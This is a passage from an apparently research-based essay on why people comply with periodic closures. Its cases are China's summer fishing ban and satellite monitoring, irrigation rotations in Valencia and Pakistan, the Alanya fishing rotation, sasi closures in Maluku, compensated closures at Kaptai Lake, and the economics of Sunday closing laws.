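China's summer fishing ban, one of those older closures, began in 1995. Each summer it stops most commercial fishing in large areas of sea for two and a half to four and a half months. Yuan (2023), in *Fishing Ban*, used the same satellite detections to compare the number of boats just before and just after the ban began each year, which did not require a record from before the rule. Yuan estimated that the number fell by about 72%.

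A sudden drop on a known date is hard to explain by prices or the weather, so it is stronger evidence of compliance than a comparison between years. But the satellite cannot identify the boats, and Yuan found signs that some boats near the maritime border were Vietnamese, so Chinese crews may have complied more than the total suggests.

This happened although inspectors saw only a minority of the fleet. In 2017 Chinese agencies inspected 76,000 fishing vessels, while about 272,000 motorised boats were working at sea at the end of 2015. That is a little over a quarter of the fleet, or less if some boats were inspected more than once. The agencies issued fines for 2,764 violations, about one for every 27 inspections. The Chilean results are a reason not to treat that as the true rate of breaches.

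The breadth of the Chinese ban may make it easier to monitor. In Chile, a seller could hide hake in a cooler behind her usual stall because she could still sell other fish. When nearly all fishing has to stop, any boat away from port is suspicious, and inspectors can check harbours instead of searching the sea. In some regions of China, crews must also hand in their gear during the ban. Stopping a whole activity is harder on participants, but leaves them less legal work in which to hide a breach.

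*Fishing under the Radar* (Bos, 2025) combined satellite images with the positions that boats broadcast, and estimated that the Chinese ban reduced fishing by up to 90%. To avoid attention, the crews who broke the ban did more of their fishing in the evening and at night and switched off their broadcasting devices. They also transferred more of their catch to other ships at sea, which reduces the need to bring illegal fish into port themselves.

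### Boats without trackers

Tracking devices seem to make a closure simpler to monitor. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) reports a boat's position to the authorities, often about once an hour. The Automatic Identification System (AIS) broadcasts a ship's position to everyone nearby, mainly to prevent collisions, and satellites can pick up the signal. Either can show whether a boat is crossing closed waters in a straight line or turning slowly back and forth, as it would to fish.

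But many boats carry neither device. Indonesia requires VMS only on fishing boats above 30 gross tons, which make up about 10% of its fleet. Elvidge and colleagues compared VMS records with nearly 1.5 million satellite detections of lit boats in Indonesian waters between 2014 and 2016, and found that 84% came from boats without VMS. Crews with a device can switch it off or transmit a false identity or position.

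Satellite radar can detect ships that show no lights and send no signal. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) used it in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* to estimate how much longline fishing (with baited hooks on very long lines) came from boats that did not broadcast their positions. The share was about 35% north of Madagascar and 10% near French Polynesia, so the figure for one sea is a poor guide to the figure for another.

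The largest study of compliance so far, *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,380 protected areas that ban industrial fishing. It found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when a satellite passed over, a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters. This radar-based average comes from the 455 areas with the most frequent images, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing*, and AIS missed almost 90% of the vessels that radar detected.

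Those results suggest much better compliance than either the Chilean trial or the Palawan index, but they are weak evidence about periodic pauses. The closures in the study are permanent, so no fleet has to stop and start again each year. They may also lie where few crews wanted to fish anyway, as Orofino acknowledges. The radar reliably detects only vessels longer than about 15 metres, and the boats that break a local closed season may be much smaller.

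A second team looked at more than 3,000 coastal protected areas, many of which allow some fishing, between 2022 and 2024. Seguin and Mouillot report in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* that industrial vessels appeared in half of these areas and that AIS did not track two-thirds of those vessels. Strictly protected areas had fewer vessels, but the full study, *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* by Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (2025), found that an area's size and remoteness mattered more than its level of protection.

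The untracked share was highest, at 80%, in the most strictly protected areas. Crews may switch off their AIS devices where fishing is illegal, or the boats that enter these areas may never have carried them. Either way, an authority relying on AIS alone would miss most of the vessels there.

Governments can make a permanent closure look successful by drawing it around water that nobody fishes. This is harder with a closed season, which usually covers grounds that the fleet fishes for the rest of the year. A 58% fall in boats on the busy grounds off Palawan is therefore better evidence of whether competitors will stop than nearly empty water in a remote reserve.

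## Taking turns: rotation rules in shared waters and pastures

Under a rotation rule, the person who loses from a breach is often close enough to see it, whereas monitoring by inspectors or satellites has to be paid for. An irrigator who keeps his gate open too long takes water from the neighbour whose turn is next, who is already waiting at the canal and can see whose gate is open. The irrigator who is still watering will likewise stop his neighbour from starting early. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), a study of communities that manage shared resources themselves, describes this monitoring as a by-product of each user's wish to get the most from a turn.

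### A turn on a canal in Valencia

On 29 May 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals near Valencia in Spain met in a monastery to approve written rules for sharing water. Some of the rules were already centuries old. Some 550 years later, when Ostrom wrote, farmers there were still meeting to revise the rules and choose officials.

The canal's officials decide whether water is abundant, low or desperately short. When it is abundant, farmers take what they need whenever the canal is running. In a severe drought, the thirstiest crops get priority. The rotation applies when water is low, which is the usual state of affairs:

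1. The branch canals receive water in a fixed order.
2. Farmers on a branch irrigate one after another, from the head of the branch to its tail.
3. Each farmer opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need. He has no time limit, but he may not waste water.
4. A farmer who is not ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round.
5. If the water moves to another branch before everyone has had a turn, the next round begins where the last one stopped.

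A farmer doesn't know exactly when his turn will come, because that depends on how much water the farmers ahead of him take. As it approaches, he works in the fields near the canal, where he can watch them. The farmers also pay ditch-riders to patrol. The ditch-riders answer to a syndic, whom the farmers elect and who must farm land on the same canal. Disputes go to a court of syndics that meets every Thursday outside the cathedral and decides on the spot, without lawyers. The syndic of the canal in dispute does not judge the case.

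In nearby Murcia and Orihuela, where water is scarcer, each farmer instead has a fixed period in which to irrigate. This probably makes a breach easier to prove, because a neighbour only has to check the time. In Valencia, he may have to argue about whether a farmer wasted water.

Two surviving books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Farmers brought roughly a third of the cases and guards the rest. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 opportunities a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those opportunities. The true rate was surely higher, about 2.4% if the guards missed as large a share of violations as Chile's market inspectors did. The estimate also counts turns when a farmer had no use for extra water, so we can't infer much from it about how people behaved when they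 were desperate.

### Why some theft persists

In *Irrigation Institutions and the Games Irrigators Play* (1991), Franz Weissing and Elinor Ostrom modelled irrigators who may steal water and neighbours who may check on them. A simplified version needs only one irrigator and the neighbour whose turn comes next.

An irrigator who steals water gains *b*, and the neighbour loses *L*. Checking takes time and trouble worth *c* to the neighbour, and uncovers a theft with probability *a*. An irrigator who is caught returns the water and pays a penalty *p*. The neighbour then gets a reward *r*, such as part of the fine or the respect of other farmers. The table gives the average payoff to the irrigator, followed by the neighbour's.

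| | Neighbour checks | Neighbour does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigator keeps to the rule | 0, −*c* | 0, 0 |
| Irrigator steals | *b* − *a*(*b* + *p*), −*c* − *L* + *a*(*L* + *r*) | *b*, −*L* |

In an example with invented values, *b*, *L* and *p* are each 10, *r* is 2.5, *c* is 1 and *a* is 0.8. If the irrigator never steals, the neighbour wastes his time by checking. But if the neighbour stops checking, the irrigator gains by stealing, which makes checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, the neighbour checks in a share *b*/[*a*(*b* + *p*)] of turns, or 62.5%, and the irrigator steals in a share *c*/[*a*(*L* + *r*)], or 10%.

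The penalty does not appear in the formula for theft. If the farmers raise the penalty from 10 to 40, the neighbour checks in only 25% of turns, and theft stays at 10%. In the earlier example of the skipper outside a closed area, a higher fine deterred breaches because the chance of punishment was fixed, whereas here the neighbour checks less often when the fine goes up.

Cheaper checking does reduce theft. If *c* falls from 1 to 0.1, the irrigator steals in 1% of turns instead of 10%. Rotation has this effect by bringing the neighbour to the canal at the right time anyway. (Rival AI developers also have a motive to watch one another, but they do not wait at each other's data centres.)

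Rotation also concentrates the loss from theft on one person. If a loss of 10 fell equally on 20 farmers and nobody received a reward, each could save only 0.4 on average by checking, at a cost of 1, so nobody would check and the irrigator would steal every time.

### Fishing spots at Alanya

In the 1960s, a growing number of crews at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, quarrelled over a few good places to set their nets. Berkes (1992), in a chapter of *Making the Commons Work*, describes the rotation they developed by trial and error. Every September they listed the licensed fishers and the named fishing sites. The sites were far enough apart that a net at one did not block the fish heading for the next. The fishers drew lots in a coffeehouse for their starting sites. Each boat then moved one site east every day until January, and one site west every day until the season ended in May.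 The migrating fish also changed direction in January, so the rotation gave every crew an equal chance at them.

In 1983, 37 boats shared 34 sites, so each boat had three days without a site in every cycle. Its crew could spend those days mending gear or fishing with longlines in deeper water.

A crew with one of the best sites for the day was sure to turn up early, so an intruder would meet the people whose site he was taking. Other crews would support the crew whose turn it was, because they wanted the same protection when their own turn came. Breaches were few, and the fishers dealt with them in the coffeehouse, through social pressure and occasionally threats of violence.

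Kaivanto (2018), in *Community-level natural resource management institutions*, works out when crews will keep to such a rotation out of self-interest. Suppose a good site yields a catch worth 14 and a poor one 6. A crew that intrudes on the good site and gets half the catch earns 7, so it gains by cheating. But if the nets obstruct each other and the intruder gets only 40%, it earns 5.6, less than it would have earned at the poor site. Rotation also deters cheating because a crew that occupies the best site all season wrongs a different colleague each day and eventually loses the goodwill of the whole fleet. Kaivanto assumes these costs rather than measuring them at Alanya, but they fit Berkes's account of how the fishers enforced the rule.

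The rotation began to erode within a few years. By the 1988–89 season, 60 boats were competing for 37 sites, so a boat could expect a site on about 62% of days, down from 92% in 1983. Existing participants had built some of the new boats to get more entries in the draw, and others belonged to relatives or friends they had recruited. An owner with three boats got three times as many turns as an owner with one, and honest owners came under pressure to add boats too.

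The crews' watchfulness could not stop this workaround because every boat was at its proper site. The fishers barred people without fishing gear from the draw, but that did not solve the problem because they had no effective limit on entries and no legal power to impose one. The organisers admitted privately that they had no authority even to strike a rule-breaker off the list.

Kaivanto reports that tourism had completely displaced fishing at Alanya by 2005. SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, notes that its contributors could find no later data on the rotation. It is therefore unclear whether the rotation ended before the fishing did.

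### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared long-lasting systems for sharing resources and drew eight design principles from them, several of which apply directly to pauses. Users should know who may take part and where the resource begins and ends. The rules should suit local conditions. Monitors should be users or answer to them, and penalties should start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence. Users also need a quick, cheap way to settle disputes, and a government that does not challenge their right to organise. Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not argue that every principle was necessary.

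New England's fishery suffered from penalties that were too low, but there is still a case for small first penalties. Ostrom argues that many people will keep a rule as long as they believe most others are keeping it. A modest fine shows everyone that somebody is enforcing the rule, without antagonising a farmer who normally complies but broke it once in an emergency. In Castellón, most fines were no more than a few pennies, and two-thirds of the people fined in a year appeared in the book only once.

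Japanese villages that closed their mountain commons for most of the year used a wider range of penalties. Many hired detectives, who patrolled on horseback in pairs and might demand only some cash or sake from an occasional offender. The village could also confiscate the harvest, tools and horses, and in extreme cases banish the offender. Penalties that rise with each offence are harder to treat as a fee than Tel Aviv's flat Sabbath fines were.

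People in the Japanese villages broke the closure rules more often just before opening day. In Hirano, a detective once found thirty people on the closed mountain, including the heads of leading households. They were cutting poles for their vegetables and thought the headman had set the opening date too late. The village upheld the rule by making them donate to the local school, but did not treat a dispute over the date as ordinary theft.

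*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that had tested the principles and found them well supported. But it is hard to separate cause from effect in case studies, because neighbours who already trust one another may find it easier both to keep a rule and to set up a court.

### Voting for a rule and breaking it

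Experiments can show what people do when a new rule replaces an old one. In *Dynamics of Rules and Resources*, Cardenas, Janssen and Bousquet describe three games about water, forests and fisheries. Researchers ran the games in villages and on university campuses in Colombia and Thailand, and each participant played only one.

*Field experiments on irrigation dilemmas* (Janssen, Bousquet and colleagues, 2012) analyses a game in which players invested in a shared water system and then took water in order, starting upstream. After ten rounds, groups played under a new allocation rule. Under rotation, players took turns going first. Whoever went first took most of the water, players adjusted their investments to their position, and the groups' overall performance fell. When the order was random, investment stayed at about its earlier level. Janssen and colleagues found that the new rules made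 earnings more equal but made the groups no more efficient.

Rotation in this game gave every player an equal chance to take too much. In Valencia, farmers must also avoid wasting water, and those who receive more of it pay more towards the canal's upkeep.

The forest game in Janssen and colleagues' *Breaking the elected rules* (2013) tested compliance more directly by letting groups vote for a harvesting rule that members could then break. Groups overharvested less once they had a rule, but members still broke it often, Colombian villagers more than the other participants. Voting for a restriction is therefore weak evidence that people will keep to it.

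### Theft upstream in Pakistan

Farmers on Pakistan's canals take fixed turns drawing water under a system called *warabandi*. The water flows from a larger channel into their shared watercourse through an outlet, or *moga*. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, has documented some farmers illegally widening the outlet to take more than their share.

The turns divide the water within a watercourse but do not control how much enters it. A wider outlet benefits the farmer whose turn comes next, so he has no reason to object. Farmers at other outlets further down the channel lose water, but they may not know who took it, and the loss is spread among them, as in the game with 20 farmers.

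Officials are supposed to close this gap, but some profit from leaving it open. According to Dialogue Earth's *In Sindh water is only for rich and powerful* (2017), a canal official in charge of 20 outlets in Sindh province used to collect about 500,000 rupees a season in illegal payments, or 25,000 per outlet. Informal sources said the price had since risen to 100,000. In Castellón, by contrast, a third of each fine went to the person who reported the breach.

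Water theft increased on channels in Punjab province where farmer organisations took over from officials. Jacoby, Mansuri and Fatima (2021), in *Decentralizing corruption*, used measurements of water flow from 2006 to 2014 to compare these channels with those that officials still ran. In an earlier version of the study, they reported that the increase was larger where bigger landowners were upstream. They argue that the reform moved disputes over water to a local level, where powerful landowners had more influence.

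Oelmann, Schulze and colleagues surveyed Pakistani farmers and did not find the usual disadvantage for those at the tail of a canal. But flow measurements covering a whole province are better evidence of theft than a survey, because farmers may not know how much water others take or may not want to say.

The Punjab reform gave local users formal control, as Ostrom's principles seem to recommend. But downstream farmers got neither monitors who answered to them nor the power to punish a large landowner. Rotation works in Valencia partly because more than 80% of the farms are smaller than one hectare, so few irrigators can intimidate the rest.

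### The agdal in Morocco's High Atlas

An *agdal* is a pasture or other shared resource that a community closes for part of the year. On the high plateau of Yagur, herders keep their animals out for three months, mainly in spring. *Assessing the economic contribution of the pastoral common of the Yagur* (Dominguez, 2022) explains that the ban lets the vegetation regrow and gives all households equal access to the pasture. Communities elect guardians to watch the land, and offenders may have to pay in cash, butter or a lamb, according to Global Diversity Foundation's *What is an agdal?* (2020).

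The agdal requires all herders to stay away at once, so nobody with a right to the grass is there to notice a flock that arrives early. In this respect it is closer to a fishing closure than to a canal rotation, where the next irrigator is waiting at the gate. The agdal depends more on its guardians and on herders' willingness to stay away.

That willingness may be weakening. New Lines Magazine's *A Model for Land Management, Morocco’s Agdals Are at Risk of Disappearing* follows a family that still moves its livestock between winter plains and summer pastures, though conditions have changed greatly. Belief in local saints has also long supported the closures, and a fine in butter cannot replace that belief if it fades.

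Shared dependence on the pasture is the condition most likely to be missing. *Adaptation and Hybridisation of Commons in Aït Oucheg Territory, High Atlas* (2021) describes a community that uses the Yagur but also has irrigated farmland and privately owned fruit trees lower down. A household that lives mainly from its trees loses little if other people's sheep arrive early, so it has less reason to spend the spring guarding grass. This is an inference from how people there make a living, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the flow measurements from Punjab.

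## Whether those bound accept the rule: who made it and who pays

Like fishers elsewhere, New England's mostly obey rules they would profit from breaking. Kuperan and Sutinen cite estimates in *Blue Water Crime* (1998) that 50–90% of fishers normally comply with fishery rules, although expected penalties are usually small.

A skipper who does not fear a fine may still stay in port because he sees the rule as legitimate. He may believe that a closure in the breeding months will leave more fish for everyone, and he may respect the authority of those who made the rule even if he would have chosen different months. Even if nobody likes the rule, he may stay in port because the other crews have done so, which means that nobody will take the fish he leaves and that his neighbours will notice if he goes out.

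Trust that others will obey can also collapse quickly. Suppose that 10 crews out of 100 always fish during a closure. Another 10 join them if they see 10 boats at sea, 10 more if they see 20, and so on. All 100 crews end up fishing, although 90 of them would have stayed in port if patrols had stopped the first 10. But if the second group joined only after seeing 15 boats, breaches would never spread beyond the first 10 crews. Kuperan and Sutinen cite estimates that about 10% of fishers in two New England shellfisheries broke major rules often and flagrantly. They argue that the authorities have to control this minority to keep everyone else complying.

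People can also misjudge what others think. Most of the fishers Bergseth (2018) studied regarded the managers as legitimate and poaching as unacceptable, but there were signs of pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly believe that most others do not share their view. A fisher who makes this mistake may abandon a rule that most of his neighbours still support.

### Trawlers off Peninsular Malaysia

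Kuperan and Sutinen tried to measure how much each motive matters. Their team interviewed 318 trawler fishers in four Malaysian states as they landed their catch. The law barred trawlers from a five-mile strip along the coast. The ban applied all year rather than periodically, but the crews faced a similar temptation. Three-quarters of the fishers interviewed admitted to fishing in the strip at least once that year.

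The researchers asked each fisher what he caught inside and outside the strip, how likely he was to be caught and convicted, and what share of local trawlers he thought broke the rule. He also rated his agreement with 12 statements about the rule and the authorities, and answered questions about a moral dilemma. The table shows how some of these answers related to breaches, with the others taken into account.

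| The fisher... | Fished in the strip at all | Days fished there |
|---|---|---|
| could catch more of value inside the strip | more likely | more |
| thought more of his colleagues broke the rule | more likely | more |
| scored higher for moral reasoning | less likely | fewer |
| thought he was more likely to be caught and convicted | no clear difference | fewer |
| thought the rule benefited all fishers | less likely | fewer |
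| thought the authorities had considered fishers' views | no clear difference | fewer (weak evidence) |
| thought the government was right to restrict fishing areas | more likely | more |

Kuperan and Sutinen offer an explanation for the surprising result in the last row. The rule keeps crews that obey it out of the strip, which leaves more fish for those that fish there illegally, so a fisher can approve of the rule because he profits from breaking it. Fishers who spent more days in the strip were also more likely to call enforcement adequate, perhaps because they did not want more of it.

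Beliefs about colleagues had a large effect. A fisher who thought that 60% of local trawlers broke the rule, instead of 40%, scored about 17 days a year higher in the researchers' model. The difference in actual days was smaller, because the model's scores can fall below zero. If he thought his own chance of being caught and convicted was 20 percentage points higher, his score fell by about 8 days. But when the researchers replaced fishers' guesses about this chance with an estimate based on patrols, engine power and spending on evasion, the effect of punishment became 11 times as large. So the study doesn't show whether colleagues' behaviour matters more than the fear of being caught. Fishers who often break a rule may also exaggerate how many others do.

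A model with only the gain and the chance of punishment scored 0.24 on McFadden's R², a measure of fit from 0 (no explanatory power) to 1 (perfect prediction). Adding morality, legitimacy and colleagues' behaviour raised it to 0.42. *Enforcement and compliance with fisheries regulations in Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines* repeated the exercise with 792 fishers and likewise concluded that deterrence explains only part of compliance. *Regulatory Compliance in Lake Victoria Fisheries* (2010) reports a similar improvement for rules on net sizes in Tanzania. But extra variables almost always improve the fit, so these results do not show that legitimacy itself makes much difference.

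In Malaysia, the evidence that legitimacy affects compliance was patchy. Fishers' views of the rule's results predicted their behaviour more consistently than their views on whether the authorities had made and enforced it fairly. This contradicts the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that fair procedures matter more. Kuperan and Sutinen suggest that people in a competitive business may care most about outcomes, but they also suspect that their questions measured legitimacy badly.

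### Sasi in the Maluku islands

Some customary closures have survived for centuries while others nearby have lapsed. In the Maluku islands of eastern Indonesia, *sasi* is a ban on harvesting a crop or a stretch of sea until the village leaders declare it open. On land it typically protects coconuts for three or four months. At sea it mostly covers sea cucumbers and top shells, which are sea snails with valuable shells. In the more traditional villages, customary guards called *kewang* patrol the closed areas.

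A survey of 63 villages in 1997–98 found that 17 still had sasi at sea. In another 18, officials remembered it but said it had died out. *Presence, Performance, and Institutional Resilience of Sasi, a Traditional Management Institution* (Harkes and Novaczek, 2002) describes the survey, and *An Institutional Analysis of Sasi Laut in Maluku, Indonesia* (Novaczek, Harkes and colleagues, 2001) gives the full results.

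Mid-sized villages were the most likely to keep marine sasi. Of the villages known to have had it, 10 of the 11 with 2,001 to 3,000 people had kept it, compared with 7 of the other 24. Every village of up to 1,000 people had lost it, so being small is not enough to protect a closure, even if neighbours in a small village can watch one another more easily. Large villages on Ambon, the most urban island, had also lost it. Their people had more contact with the city, more ways to earn a living and less attachment to custom.

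Who ran the closure also mattered. Marine sasi had died out in 2 of the 12 villages where customary leaders still took part in sasi, but in 7 of the 11 where only the church ran it. When researchers asked why sasi had weakened or disappeared, villagers most often mentioned a church takeover (13 of 43 comments), followed by poor leadership (11).

This is surprising at first, because churches were among the most stable and respected bodies in the villages. Church sasi on coconuts begins with a shared prayer, and people expect God to punish anyone who breaks it. But the churches did not want to enforce closures at sea. Fishing mattered too much to people's incomes, so some were bound to break the rule, and church leaders thought divine punishment too severe for them. (Churches elsewhere have been readier to back a pause, joining trade unions in support of Sunday closing laws.)

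The figures probably overstate the harm churches did. Some villages handed sasi to the church because compliance was already poor or their leaders had fallen out, and marine sasi might have lapsed there anyway. In Haruku village, on the island of the same name, people asked the church to protect coconuts and cloves when theft became common, while the kewang continued to guard the sea, and both closures survived. Marine sasi had also survived in all three Muslim villages where it had become a commercial arrangement, with neither clergy nor customary leaders in charge. Three villages are too few to prove much, but they suggest a closure can outlast the beliefs it began with.

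Quarrels over who was entitled to rule did more obvious damage. A 1979 law replaced Indonesia's customary village governments with a standard structure under an elected head. In Nolloth, the village elected a man from its hereditary ruling family, most of the customary council joined the new one, and sasi remained strong. In Hulaliu, the village head ignored the rights of the kewang, and people suspected that money from the harvest had gone missing. The kewang withdrew, breaches increased and sasi lapsed. Some of the village head's opponents later used destructive fishing methods to undermine his authority, and a better argument for the closure would probably not have stopped them.

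Villagers also cared who received the harvest. When top shells became valuable in the 1960s, Nolloth's government stopped the communal harvest and began auctioning the right to collect them. Some villagers resented losing their share. Sasi nearly broke down in the 1980s, when the proceeds seemed to be going to the village head instead of the public. Tuhaha's leaders wanted to revive sasi and auction the harvest, but fishers there said they would respect a new closure only if they benefited directly.

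The researchers did not count breaches, so the survey is better evidence of which closures lasted than of how well people obeyed them. In villages with working sasi, guards typically caught an offender two or three times a year, but they may have missed many others, as Chile's market inspectors did. The numbers of top shells and sea cucumbers may be a better clue. Both were extremely rare in villages without sasi, even where the habitat suited them. This suggests that the closures protected them, although villages may also have abandoned sasi once there was nothing left to protect.

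### Two villages in the South Pacific

*Multiple Drivers of Local (Non-) Compliance in Community-Based Marine Resource Management* (Rohe, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) examines why people break closures that their own community has made, in a village of about 350 people in Fiji and one of about 1,000 in Solomon Islands. The Fijian village had closed an area about ten years before the study and since reopened a small part of it for a few days at a time, when a chief or another important villager died. The Solomon Islands closure was permanent.

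The researchers interviewed 99 villagers and officials. They asked villagers about their neighbours' behaviour, because few people in a small village will confess to poaching. People broke the rules for three main reasons: they had less respect for the rules and the leaders who made them, they had more to gain because they could sell fish or had no other income, and they saw little risk of punishment. Local leaders had limited power to punish anyone, since national law generally did not recognise their closures.

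These causes can reinforce one another. When a road or a new buyer makes fish more valuable, more people poach. If the chief cannot punish them, he loses respect, and others see less reason to obey the closure. Interviews in two villages can reveal such a process but not how much each cause contributes.

People may comply better with rules when they take part in decisions. In *Levels and drivers of fishers' compliance with marine protected areas* (Arias, Cinner and colleagues, 2015), fishers and tour operators around 12 protected areas in Costa Rica reported better compliance where people had more say, where fishers had several sources of income, and where the government acted effectively against illegal fishing. The evidence on having a say was only suggestive, because the range of plausible effects included zero. The same people rated both the government's efforts and their neighbours'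 compliance, so a generally contented person may have rated both highly.

### Who bears the cost

A closure of the same length for everyone can cost some people far more than others. In *Quantifying the Short-Term Costs of Conservation Interventions for Fishers at Lake Alaotra*, Wallace, Milner-Gulland and colleagues used records of about 1,600 fishing trips to estimate the effect of closing the lake, in Madagascar, in October and November. Without those months, the average catch per trip would fall by 25% for fishers with gill nets but only 4% for those with traps. Gill-net fishers would lose more because low water makes fish much easier to net at that time of year. The real losses would be larger, because these figures leave out the income from trips that fishers could no longer make. Local fishers earned a median of about $1.36 a day, so few could have had much saved.

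The lake already had a closed season, from 15 November to 15 January, when rice farming was busy and fishers could find other work. Most of the fish spawned earlier, but moving the closure to protect them would have stopped fishing when it was most profitable and other jobs were scarce. The existing dates cost fishers less income, but that was evidently not enough to make the rule hold. In interviews, 72% of fishers said that they fished during the closed season, and enforcement was generally lacking.

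Compensating fishers is one way to close a fishery on the dates that most help the fish, even when those dates cost fishers more income. The strongest evidence on whether it works comes from Kaptai Lake in Bangladesh, where fishing is banned from May to July. Shalehin, Parvez and colleagues (2022), in *A case study of illegal fishing causes during seasonal fishery closure*, recruited 260 fishers before the 2020 closure and telephoned them every week to ask whether they were fishing. Of the 231 they were able to follow, 108 (47%) broke the ban, although almost all knew about it and patrols usually went out every day.

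The government gave some households 20 kilograms of rice a month during the closure. The study's percentages imply these numbers:

| | Fished illegally | Stopped | Share who fished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received rice | 19 | 112 | 15% |
| Received no rice | 89 | 11 | 89% |

Compensation therefore reached about nine in ten of those who stopped fishing. The difference in compliance is very large, and rice was still linked to compliance after the researchers allowed for influences such as debt and second jobs. But the difference probably overstates the effect of the rice. Officials did not assign it at random and may have favoured households they expected to comply. Recipients also had a reason to hide illegal fishing from anyone who called, even though the researchers promised confidentiality. The study had no earlier season without rice for comparison, so it cannot show how much compliance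 rose.

All 19 recipients who fished said the rice was not enough, but so did 77% of those who stopped. The groups differed more clearly on timing, with 11 of the 19 who fished (58%) complaining that the rice had arrived late, compared with 31% of those who stopped. Late rice is little help to a family that needs food in the first week of May, which may help explain the difference, though the numbers are small.

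Fishers with loans from non-governmental lenders, however, were more likely to fish illegally. These loans carried interest of more than 20%, and most of these lenders require weekly repayments, which continue during the closure. Fishers with a second occupation were less likely to break the ban.

The fishers sold their illegal catch for over a third less per kilogram than they earned in the open season, while the traders who bought it roughly doubled their profit or more. Two-thirds of the offenders had taken money from traders on condition that they sell them the catch. Action against the traders might therefore reduce illegal fishing and cause less hardship than heavier fines on the crews.

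Paying fishers to observe a closure does not always work. In part of the Brazilian Amazon, fishers received cash for stopping during the closed season but continued to fish because enforcement was weak. Compensation lets fishers afford to stop, but it gives them a financial reason to do so only if the authorities can withhold it from those who keep fishing.

Ghana first closed the season for small-scale fishers from 15 May to 15 June 2019, skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, and moved the closure to July in 2021 and 2022. In autumn 2021, most of the fishers surveyed in Apam and Winneba said they had received no compensation. They also doubted that one month was long enough to rebuild the stock, especially while illegal fishing methods continued during the rest of the year.

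But the closure had the support of local chiefs, who already banned fishing every Tuesday and presented the new rule as a similar measure. Fishers generally said their leaders' support mattered. So many people in these towns seem to have respected the leaders who asked them to stop fishing, while doubting that stopping would do much good. A community leader in Winneba insisted that nobody had gone to sea during the ban. Without an independent count of boats, it is unclear whether the chiefs' support made up for the missing payments in Ghana.

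### Telling acceptance apart from low cost and fear

People may call a rule fair because they lose little by it. In a hypothetical fishery, 100 fishers have another job, and 80 of them call a closure fair. Another 100 have no other job, and only 20 of them call it fair. In the first group 90% comply and in the second 30%, whatever they think of the rule. Among all those who call the closure fair, 78% comply, compared with 42% of the rest. A researcher who ignored the second jobs would conclude that believing a closure is fair nearly doubles compliance, although it has no effect in this example.

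Researchers can remove this error by comparing fishers with similar incomes, as Kuperan and Sutinen did when they accounted for the value of the catch. But researchers can adjust only for costs they have measured. Strong enforcement creates a similar problem, since people may call a rule right once they have no choice but to obey it. Someone who has broken a rule may also call it unfair as an excuse.

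Many people may also say they support a rule that no longer functions. In the case-study villages without sasi, 70% of fishers told Novaczek and colleagues that it was important. Most had no closure to obey, so they could praise sasi without giving up any fishing. Such approval may help leaders who want to revive a closure, but it is weak evidence of who would stop fishing.

A better test would change who makes the rule while keeping its content, cost and enforcement the same. Groups in an experiment could vote on a catch limit, and a computer could then randomly select which groups' votes count. Among the groups that voted for the limit, some would get it through their own vote, while others would have the same limit imposed on them. If the groups whose votes counted complied better, the difference would have to come from how the rule was made. Comparing groups that chose a limit with groups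 that rejected one would not be enough, because those that chose it may have been more cooperative from the start.

Researchers could study cost in the same way by compensating randomly chosen villages. If people in those villages complied more and were more likely to believe the rule was fair, acceptance would depend at least partly on who pays. Researchers would need to use satellites or disguised shoppers to measure compliance, because people who receive rice may give the answers they think will keep them receiving it.

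It would also help to follow the same fishers for several seasons and record their opinions before each closure. A jump in the price of fish or a broken patrol boat would then test whether those opinions affect compliance. If fishers who had called the rule fair kept complying while others with the same income and chance of being caught went back to sea, a small loss of income or fear of being caught could not easily explain the difference. Shalehin and colleagues' weekly calls show that following fishers closely is feasible, but they covered only one closure and relied on the fishers' own reports.

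Indonesia's 1979 law unintentionally came closer to a real test, because it changed who governed the villages without directly changing the price of shellfish. Sasi fared better where customary leaders kept a place in the new government, but those villages may have had stronger customs to begin with. Ten of the 18 recorded losses of marine sasi happened before 1970, so the law cannot explain most of them. In Hulaliu, the dispute over authority led to breaches partly because the guards stopped patrolling, which makes the effect of lost legitimacy hard to separate from that of lost enforcement.

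## Sunday closing laws: why some lasted and others were repealed

How a pause gains and loses political support is easier to study in Sunday closing laws than in Maluku's sasi closures. When a legislature or court ends a Sunday closing law, there is a record of the date and often of who wanted the change. Villages rarely recorded exactly when a sasi closure lapsed.

### What shops gain by closing together

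Shops lose little from a common closing day if customers do their Sunday shopping on other days. Suppose two furniture shops each make a gross profit of $5,000 a week. A shop that opens alone on Sunday takes $1,000 of gross profit from its rival, and opening costs $400 in wages and heating. The table shows what a shop keeps each week in two cases, one where all Sunday sales come from other days and one where Sunday opening also brings in $1,200 of profit that neither shop would otherwise have made.

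| | No new trade | $1,200 of new trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both close | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Both open | $4,600 | $5,200 |
| It opens, rival closes | $5,600 | $6,800 |
| It closes, rival opens | $4,000 | $4,000 |

Each shop earns more by opening on Sunday, whatever its rival does and whether or not Sunday opening brings in new trade. If it brings in none, a law that keeps both shops closed saves each of them $400 a week, so both have a reason to support it. If it brings in enough, the law costs each of them $200 a week, so both have a reason to lobby for repeal.

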